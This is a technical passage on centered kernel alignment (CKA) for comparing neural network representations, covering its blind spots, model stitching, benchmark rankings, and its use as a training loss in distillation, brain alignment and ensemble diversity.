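4. Divide by the geometric mean of each readout's average agreement with itself. The constants cancel, which leaves CKA.

A high average can include a complete failure on one task. The small representations X and Y from the section on the formula have a CKA of 0.99, but only X has the weak pattern that separates odd-numbered examples from even-numbered ones. If the task is to tell odd from even, the readout from X has the right sign for every example, while the readout from Y is always zero. Harvey and colleagues also give a formula for the agreement on the worst possible task, and for X and Y that agreement is 0.

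The result depends on two assumptions. The random tasks assign targets without regard to how similar the examples are, whereas real tasks usually give similar targets to similar examples. The penalty also discourages the readout from using weak signals, because they require large weights. If the penalty is instead on the size of the readout's output, the same derivation gives mean squared CCA, which weights weak and strong signals equally. The linear probes in the deletion test could evidently use small components, which may be why their accuracy fell long before CKA did.

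Harvey and colleagues also found that the Procrustes distance is stricter than an average over tasks. If two suitably normalized representations have a small Procrustes distance, their readouts must be close on average. But readouts that are close on average guarantee a small Procrustes distance only when the difference between the two Gram matrices is concentrated in a few directions. If that difference has a participation ratio of 100, for example, the average distance between readouts can't exceed 0.2, while the Procrustes distance can be much larger. The centered kernel distance has a similar meaning to CKA. Xiong and colleagues note that it is the average distance between the two readouts over random tasks.

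### Early layers of trained, memorizing and untrained networks

Davari and colleagues compared three kinds of small image network: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one that memorized the same images with random labels, and one left untrained. Across five seeds, the early layers of the normally trained network had high CKA with those of both the others. If high CKA were a sign of shared learning, these scores would mean that memorizing random labels, or not training at all, produces much the same early features as learning the task.

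The filters in the first two layers looked completely different in the three networks, but different filters can preserve the same similarities between pictures. Linear probes gave stronger evidence of a difference, showing that the features were not equally useful. Much of the CKA score probably comes from similarities already present in the inputs, which even random layers tend to preserve.

Late layers better indicate what a network has learned. In one example from the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of ResNets with different shares of random labels. CKA separated the groups perfectly at the last hidden layer.

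High CKA can also be misleading about a single network over time. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Mirzadeh and colleagues on networks that learned several tasks in sequence, in which CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped sharply.

### Different heat maps, nearly the same outputs

Davari and colleagues also showed that a network's CKA scores can change a great deal while its behaviour barely changes. They started from a small CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 85.9% and trained it to produce CKA heat maps of their choosing while holding its outputs nearly fixed. In one version, all the layers became highly similar, and accuracy was 85.5%. In another, similarity fell between all the layers, and accuracy was 85.4%. They also produced heat maps that resembled a Christmas tree and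 a goblin, with accuracies of 85.5% and 85.3%.

Scores from an RBF kernel were nearly as easy to change. Raising the similarity of all layers left accuracy at 85.4%, and lowering it left accuracy at 84.3%, the largest loss in these tests.

The same approach worked on ResNet-34s that were two, four and five times the usual width. Their heat maps normally differ from that of a thin network, but after the extra training they looked nearly identical to it:

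| Width | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| 4 times | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| 5 times | 93.7% | 93.2% |

These networks show what is possible rather than what usually happens, and Davari and colleagues don't intend to cast doubt on earlier work that used CKA. Networks with similar accuracy can also behave differently on unusual inputs, as the fine-tuned BERT models did. But the results do show that we can't infer a network's accuracy from its heat map or assume that good performance requires a particular pattern.

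### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Model stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's representation. Csiszárik and colleagues ran each image through the first layers of one network, passed the activations through a linear stitching layer, and fed the result into the later layers of a second network. They trained only the stitching layer. If the combined network is accurate, a linear map can turn the first network's representation into one that the second network can use.

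Networks with the same design but different seeds worked well when stitched together. For most layers of a ResNet-20, the stitched network was nearly as accurate as the second network on its own. Stitching after the first convolutional layer gave the worst result, which was still 80% of the second network's accuracy.

Stitching results disagreed with CKA in two experiments. In the first, the researchers started with the stitching layer that best reproduced the second network's activations, by squared error, and then trained that layer to improve the combined network's predictions. The training improved the predictions but lowered CKA between the stitched activations and the second network's own, so making the activations more useful evidently didn't require making them more similar.

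The second experiment used a ResNet stitched to itself through a layer that initially changed nothing. The layer was then trained to lower CKA while keeping the predictions accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no change in accuracy. By comparison, when separately trained ResNets were stitched together, the stitched activations had an average CKA of 0.92 with the second network's own activations.

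High CKA doesn't guarantee that layers from two networks will work together either. Rotating a layer's activations leaves their CKA with the originals at 1, but the later layers were trained on the original directions and usually fail on the rotated ones. The rotation loses no information, and a stitching layer inserted before the later layers can undo it.

Csiszárik and colleagues also tested how well variance measures the importance of a direction. They limited the stitching layer to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Accuracy was much better when they chose the dimensions to improve the predictions than when they chose them to reproduce as much of the variance as possible. This is a problem for any index that weights directions by variance, including CKA.

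Stitching also has weaknesses as a test of similarity. Training may fail to find the best stitching layer, so a poor result doesn't prove that the networks are incompatible. Networks that do different things can also stitch well. Csiszárik and colleagues joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained to recognize attributes of celebrities' faces, such as whether a person is smiling. Even at the last layers tested, the combined network kept 97% of the second network's accuracy, although always guessing the more common answer would have kept 88%. The ImageNet network had features that were useful for faces, but it had never learned to recognize those attributes.

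### Networks that differ only by a linear map

*Contravariance Theory* explains how networks that work well when stitched together can still have a low CKA. Two layers meet its weaker definition of alignment if a linear map plus a constant turns one layer's activations into the other's. Such a map can undo the rescaling and duplication of features that lower CKA.

In the other direction, the paper proves that a near-perfect CKA guarantees a good fit after rotation and overall scaling, and therefore a good linear map. But the score has to be extremely close to 1. In the example with 745 deleted components, CKA was 0.99 while the Procrustes score was only 0.72.

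The theory predicts that ridge regression will follow behaviour more closely than CKA does among networks that perform a hard task well. Ridge regression predicts one layer from the other, with a penalty on large weights. Bo and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, with CKA and RSA correlating better with behavioural measures than ridge regression did. *Contravariance Theory* acknowledges this result but points out that many of the networks in the comparison had random filters and performed badly, so they fall outside the theory. Nobody appears to have tested the prediction only on networks that perform well.

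### Where CKA ranks in benchmarks

CKA's overall ranks in the ReSi benchmark, such as its first place for language models, combine results from tests of quite different things. Klabunde and colleagues publish detailed scores for one graph network (GraphSAGE), one language model (a BERT model that classifies film reviews) and one vision model (a ResNet18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes). The table gives CKA's score, with its place among the 24 measures in brackets. A score of 1 is perfect, and tied measures share the better place.

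| What CKA should detect | GraphSAGE | BERT | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | 0.27 (10th) | −0.06 (10th) | 0.36 (1st) |
| Differences in individual predictions | 0.58 (4th) | 0.48 (7th) | 0.30 (3rd) |
| Share of random training labels | 0.66 (6th) | 0.59 (7th) | 1.00 (1st) |
| Reliance on a planted shortcut | 1.00 (1st) | 0.38 (13th) | 1.00 (1st) |
| Amount of altered training data | 0.75 (11th) | 0.61 (2nd) | 0.90 (5th) |
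| Distance between layers | 0.89 (14th) | 0.96 (8th) | 0.87 (5th) |

The first two rows show direct tests of behaviour on networks that differ only in their seeds. CKA's correlations there are modest at best, and for BERT it did not predict accuracy. No measure did well on ResNet18 accuracy, where the top score is 0.36. CKA did better in the next three rows, where the researchers deliberately trained groups of networks in different ways, except on BERT's reliance on shortcuts.

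CKA didn't come first in any of the six tests for BERT in this example, so its first place for language models must come from consistent results across tests, or from other models and data. For predicting differences in output, Klabunde and colleagues suggest Jaccard similarity for vision models, distance correlation for language models and RSA for graph networks.

Other benchmarks test whether an index can distinguish families of networks, meaning groups with similar designs or training. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) scored each index by how well it separated pairs within a family from pairs across families, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RSA scored 0.93, Procrustes 0.90 and linear regression 0.81. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) likewise found that geometry-preserving measures separated families better than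 CCA. It groups linear CKA with RSA because the two are equivalent with the right centering.

These results favour CKA for identifying how a network was built, which is different from identifying how it behaves. Two families of networks can solve a task equally well with different geometry, as the recurrent networks in the last section did. An index that reliably separates such families would give low similarity scores to pairs of networks that do the same thing.

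The choice of index also matters more for some comparisons than for others. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) used RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes to compare 27 representations, including trained audio models, fixed spectral features and controls. The three indices ranked the full set similarly, largely because all three separated the trained models from the controls. With the controls removed, they agreed much less on the remaining 16, and CKA's ranking of the trained models differed most from the others. An index can therefore look reliable in a broad comparison without settling which of two good models is closer to a reference.

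## What happens when CKA is used as a training loss?

Researchers can also train a network to raise or lower its CKA with another network. Davari and colleagues did this to produce heat maps of their choosing, but most uses are practical, such as training a small network to copy a large one. Using a similarity index as a training loss is a harder test of the index than using it to measure similarity, because gradient descent can improve the score in ways the researcher did not want.

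### The loss and its gradient

CKA suits training because it changes smoothly with the activations, so it has a gradient. It also accepts layers of different widths without a learned projection, which is an extra layer that translates one network's activations into the other's. The usual loss is:

total loss = task loss + λ(1 − CKA)

Here λ sets how much the match counts. The network being copied normally stays fixed, so only X changes. Let K̂ and L̂ be the centered Gram matrices, each divided by its own norm. CKA is their dot product, and its gradient takes two steps:

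1. A change in K affects both the dot product and the norm of K. The derivative of CKA with respect to K is (L̂ − CKA · K̂)/‖K‖.
2. Since K = XXᵀ, the chain rule multiplies this by 2X.

For centered X, the result is:

gradient of CKA = (2/‖K‖)(L̂ − CKA · K̂)X

Each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of all the examples' activations. The weight for examples i and j is positive if their entry in L̂ is larger than CKA times their entry in K̂. If, by this comparison, a beagle and a poodle are more alike in the fixed network than in the one being trained, a training step adds some of the poodle's activations to the beagle's and vice versa. If they are less alike, the step subtracts them. The gradient has no component that scales all the activations up or down together, because CKA doesn't depend on their overall size.

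The gradient can strengthen only patterns that the network being trained already has. In the small representations from the section on the formula, X completely lacks the strongest pattern in Z, so following the gradient from X towards Z would shrink X's weak unit and then stall at a CKA of 0.11. A real network probably has at least a trace of most patterns, but a faint trace grows slowly at first.

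### Teaching a small network to copy a large one

In knowledge distillation, a small network (the student) learns from a larger trained one (the teacher). The basic method trains the student to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. Other methods also match the two networks' hidden layers, which usually differ in width.

Saha, Bialkowski and Khalifa (2022), in *Distilling Representational Similarity using Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA)*, used the loss above with λ = 1. They trained a ResNet18 and a MobileNetV2 (a compact image network) as students, matching the last pooling layer on batches of 128 images. They report that CKA did better on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet than three other losses that match similarities between examples: similarity-preserving distillation, correlation congruence and relational distillation. They used a single random seed, so small differences could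 be due to chance.

Saha and colleagues argue that the older losses force the student to copy the scale of the teacher's activations. This is not quite right for similarity-preserving distillation, which divides each row of the Gram matrix by its norm and so already cancels a uniform change of scale. But it doesn't center the matrix, so a constant offset in the activations can still affect the loss.

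Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Centered Kernel Alignment in Knowledge Distillation*, analysed what a CKA loss optimizes. With the constants corrected, their main identity is:

CKA = 1 − ½‖K̂ − L̂‖²

Raising CKA is the same as reducing the squared error between the two networks' normalized Gram matrices, which are tables of similarities between examples. Some researchers argue that this error is an upper bound on a form of maximum mean discrepancy, because an average of squared differences is at least the square of the average difference. But the entries of a centered Gram matrix always average zero, so for properly centered CKA the bound shows only that the error is not negative, which is true of any squared error.

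Their method applies CKA to a hidden layer and to the outputs, where it compares both examples and classes. They tested it on CIFAR-100 with nine pairs of teacher and student. The average accuracies over the nine pairs were:

| What the student matches | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.4% |
| Hidden activations, by direct regression (FitNet) | 71.3% |
| Uncentered similarities (similarity-preserving distillation) | 72.1% |
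| Output probabilities | 72.8% |
| Hidden layer, by CKA | 73.9% |
| Hidden layer and outputs, by CKA | 74.9% |

The best rival methods did about as well as the combined CKA method. It and a recent method that matches only outputs each averaged 75.2% on the eight pairs for which both have results. On ImageNet, the combined CKA method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 72.3%, compared with 70.7% for ordinary output matching.

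CKA's main efficiency advantage is that it needed no extra parameters, while the projection layers of two strong competing methods added 17 to 24 million. Training with CKA was still about a fifth slower than with output matching alone, at 11.3 batches per second instead of 14.3.

Outside distillation, *Training the Untrainable* (2024) uses the same 1 − CKA term to align a target network with a guide network, so that the target takes on some of the guide's built-in tendencies.

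### What CKA adds to simpler losses

Dasgupta and Cohn (2025) make the clearest comparison with regression in *Improving Language Model Distillation through Hidden State Matching*. They trained the same students with a CKA loss, with a linear projection followed by squared error, and with no loss on the hidden layers. All the students also learned from the teacher's outputs. The CKA loss was 1 − √CKA, which has a steeper gradient than 1 − CKA when CKA is below 0.25.

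The table shows results for summarizing news articles (the XSum data set), scored by ROUGE-L, and for translating English into Romanian, scored by BLEU. Both scores measure overlap with human-written text. The teachers scored 36.5 ROUGE-L and 27.0 BLEU.

| Student | No hidden-layer loss | Linear projection | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer, 80 million parameters | 27.4 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| Summarizer, 239 million | 34.7 | 35.2 | 35.8 |
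| Translator, 122 million | 8.8 | 8.0 | 18.7 |
| Translator, 300 million | 23.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 |

CKA helped every student, especially the smallest ones, while the linear projection made the smallest students worse. For the 122-million-parameter translator, the projection loss never converged in the first stage of training, so the 10.7-point gap partly reflects a failed run. Dasgupta and Cohn also gave every loss term the same weight. Squared error has no upper limit, whereas a CKA term can't exceed 1, so a smaller weight might have helped the projection.

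Training with CKA didn't always converge. When the teacher was Flan-T5, a 3-billion-parameter model, two of the four students converged only after starting from the weights of other students. With the linear projection, none of the four converged.

A cosine loss, which rewards a student's hidden vectors for pointing in the same direction as the teacher's, works only when the two layers have equal width. DistilBERT, a well-known student of BERT, was trained with this loss. A CKA student with about the same number of parameters matched or beat DistilBERT on all eight language tasks. On judging grammar, for example, it scored 50.2 and DistilBERT scored 49.0. But the CKA student had twelve narrow layers and DistilBERT had six wide ones, so the loss may not explain the difference. A student with the same shape as the CKA student, but trained with the linear projection instead, scored 46.5.

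CKA's advantage was smaller in Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment*. They distilled a 24-layer BERT into a 6-layer one, matched a single layer, and compared CKA with the Procrustes distance from earlier sections:

| Training signal | Grammar | Entailment | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 51.0 | 61.7 | 81.6 |
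| Labels and teacher's outputs | 51.5 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| Labels, outputs and CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| Labels, outputs and Procrustes | 55.0 | 65.7 | 83.5 |
| CKA only | 10.7 | 47.3 | 68.3 |

The grammar score is a correlation multiplied by 100, and the other two are accuracies. Adding CKA to training on labels and the teacher's outputs raised the student's scores by less than one point, while adding Procrustes raised them by two to four. A second test used a 1.3-billion-parameter language model distilled from one with 13 billion, and scored the smaller model's answers to instructions. Its scores under the two losses differed by about 0.1 points or less.

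The last row shows that matching a hidden layer doesn't transfer the teacher's abilities. With CKA as the only training signal, the student did little better than guessing on grammar and no better than guessing on the other two tasks. Part of the reason is that nothing trained its final classifier. CKA also ignores rotation, so the student's later layers still have to learn how to use the matched layer. *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?* (2025) objects to hidden-layer matching more generally, arguing that a representation matters only through its effect on the output.

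It is also unclear whether the gains extend to pretraining language models that generate text. *A Compute-Matched Study of Hidden Layer Distillation for LLM Pre-Training* used a 3.4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 teacher, two smaller students, and up to 168 billion tokens of text. Hidden-layer distillation didn't consistently beat ordinary output matching when both used the same amount of computation.

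### Small batches

Each training step computes CKA on only one batch, so the small-sample bias is much worse than in most measurements. With a batch of two examples, CKA is always 1, so the loss has zero gradient. This happens because centering places the two examples at opposite points, which makes every Gram matrix a multiple of the same 2 × 2 matrix.

Small batches are a practical problem in object detection, where large images often limit each processor to two or four at a time. Zhou and colleagues trained a student detector with three images per processor. Its average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 37.4 without distillation and 36.4 with a CKA loss. When they cut each feature map into patches and compared those, the score rose to 40.3, close to the teacher's 41.0. Patches gave CKA more items to compare, but they also raised the score for output matching from 37.2 to 39.3, so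 much of the gain may not be specific to CKA. A maximum mean discrepancy loss with patches reached 38.5.

With patches, batch size made little difference. Average precision was 39.9 with a total batch of 4 images, 40.3 with 8 or 12, and 40.0 with 16.

Even a batch of 128 is small for a wide layer. If the pooling layers of a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 (512 and 2,048 units) held pure noise, their biased CKA on 128 images would be about 0.87. This bias affects the gradient because it isn't constant. It grows with the participation ratio of each representation, and training can change the student's ratio. If the teacher's ratio is 50, a student that raises its own from 10 to 50 by spreading its variance more evenly increases the CKA expected by chance from 0.18 to 0.39, without matching the teacher on any pair of images.

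An experiment by Bhattarai and colleagues may show this effect. Their artificial teacher consisted of 22,026 vectors in 1,000 dimensions, nearly at right angles to one another. They adjusted 500-dimensional student vectors to match it, in batches of 256. The CKA loss fell close to zero, yet far fewer of the student's vectors stayed nearly at right angles than with a Procrustes loss. In a batch of this size, the diagonal of the similarity matrix, which holds each vector's similarity to itself, accounts for about 80% of the teacher's sum of squared similarities. A student can match the diagonal while getting the similarities between different vectors wrong.

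They also prove that the CKA loss can stay small while the Gram matrices differ a lot. They do this by shrinking the teacher's Gram matrix and adding a constant to every entry, two changes that CKA ignores by design.

The unbiased HSIC estimator removes most of the bias, but the signal is still noisy. On a batch of eight, the debiased score of two unrelated layers typically differs from zero by about 0.22. Dasgupta and Cohn instead add up the covariance matrices of several batches before computing CKA, which increases the effective sample size. CKA also requires subtracting each feature's mean over the examples. They say that layer normalization, a standard step in transformers, has usually centered the activations already, but it subtracts each token's mean over its features, so code that relies on it would compute an uncentered score.

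### When a few large directions satisfy the loss

Because CKA gives more weight to high-variance components, a student can nearly satisfy the loss by copying only a few of them. If one component holds half of the teacher's variance and a hundred equal ones share the rest, copying the large one alone gives a CKA of 0.995. Copying the others can raise CKA by only 0.005, and the task loss will usually outweigh that gain. CKA distillation is therefore most useful when the teacher's high-variance components contain the information the student needs.

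Some methods use this preference. *MIPIC* trains nested text embeddings, in which the first few dozen numbers must work as a shorter embedding on their own, so that a user can cut the embedding down to save memory. For each length, the method picks the tokens that matter most to the sentence, with more tokens for longer versions. It then applies a 1 − CKA loss between the shortened and full activations of those tokens.

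The shortened version consists of columns from the full one, so the loss is low when those columns hold the largest components. This helps if the largest components carry most of the meaning. *MIPIC* reports strong results for models from TinyBERT to Qwen3, with the clearest advantage at the shortest lengths. The method also matches attention patterns and passes information from later layers to earlier ones, so CKA is only one possible source of the gain.

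### Training image networks towards brain recordings

In 2023, Dapello and colleagues used a CKA loss to make image networks respond more like the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing that helps recognize objects. According to Murphy and colleagues, the trained networks agreed better with human behaviour and were more robust to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause mistakes.

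Both results concern behaviour, so they are better evidence than a higher CKA would be, but their cause is less clear. Murphy and colleagues point out that the study doesn't specify a debiased estimator. With the biased one, a network could lower its loss partly by spreading its variance over more components, regardless of what the neurons had responded to. Training a second network on the same recordings with the images shuffled would show whether the results came from this spreading or from matching the neurons' responses to the images.

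The benefit may not depend on CKA either. Murphy and colleagues cite Pirlot and colleagues, who used a version of CCA to make networks more brain-like and found that the networks became more accurate and more robust.

### Pushing networks apart

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task. When its members disagree about an input, the input may be unlike anything in the training data. But members that have learned nearly the same features tend to make the same confident mistakes. For this reason, in *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA*, Smerkous, Bai and Li (2024) trained ensembles to have low CKA between their members.

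Minimizing CKA directly to make two networks differ works poorly when they are very similar. CKA is the cosine of the angle φ between their centered Gram matrices, so its slope with respect to φ has magnitude sin φ, which approaches zero as the angle does. The gradient is therefore weakest when the networks most need separating. (The gradient formula gives the same result, because L̂ − CKA · K̂ shrinks to zero as the matrices become identical.) This matters less in distillation, where a student with such a high score has almost reached its target.

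Smerkous and colleagues replace the cosine with hyperspherical energy, which treats the normalized Gram matrices as points on a sphere that repel one another like electric charges. Each pair adds φ⁻ˢ to the loss, where s is a positive number. With s = 2, the size of the push is 2/φ³:

| CKA between two members | Push from CKA | Push from hyperspherical energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 22 |
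| 0.99 | 0.14 | 705 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 22,000 |

The energy grows without limit as two members become identical, so the method also needs smoothing terms.

To illustrate the difference, Smerkous and colleagues placed random points on an ordinary sphere. Minimizing the cosines left them in two clusters on opposite sides, while minimizing the energy spread them evenly. The example exaggerates the problem for CKA, because centered Gram matrices are never more than 90° apart, so they can't form opposite clusters.

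They then tested how well the ensembles' uncertainty separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The score is the chance, in percent, that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so random guessing scores 50. In the first column, the familiar images are handwritten digits and the unfamiliar ones are clothing. In the other two, the familiar images are photographs and the unfamiliar ones are house numbers. Some rows use Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which trains the ensemble members together and makes them repel one another.

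| Method | Digits or clothing | CIFAR-10 or house numbers | TinyImageNet or house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 86.1 | 96.2 | 89.8 |
| Ensemble with energy | 94.7 | 96.7 | 92.7 |
| SVGD with plain CKA | 89.2 | 96.1 | 94.1 |
| SVGD with energy | 94.4 | 96.0 | 94.1 |
| Ensemble with energy and artificial outliers | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 |

Adding the energy term to an ordinary ensemble improved detection in all three tests and changed accuracy by no more than about 0.2 percentage points. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, improved on CIFAR-10 but worsened in the other two tests.

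The evidence that energy works better than plain CKA is weaker. The SVGD results differ clearly only in the first test, where those for plain CKA also varied widely between runs. Plain CKA did better when TinyImageNet networks had to detect CIFAR-10 images, scoring 78.4 against 72.1.

The near-perfect scores in the last row come from a method that also trains on artificial outliers, such as random grids, noise and badly distorted pictures. On those images, it lowers the similarity between members and also trains the members directly to be uncertain. The uncertainty training could account for much of the improvement even without CKA.
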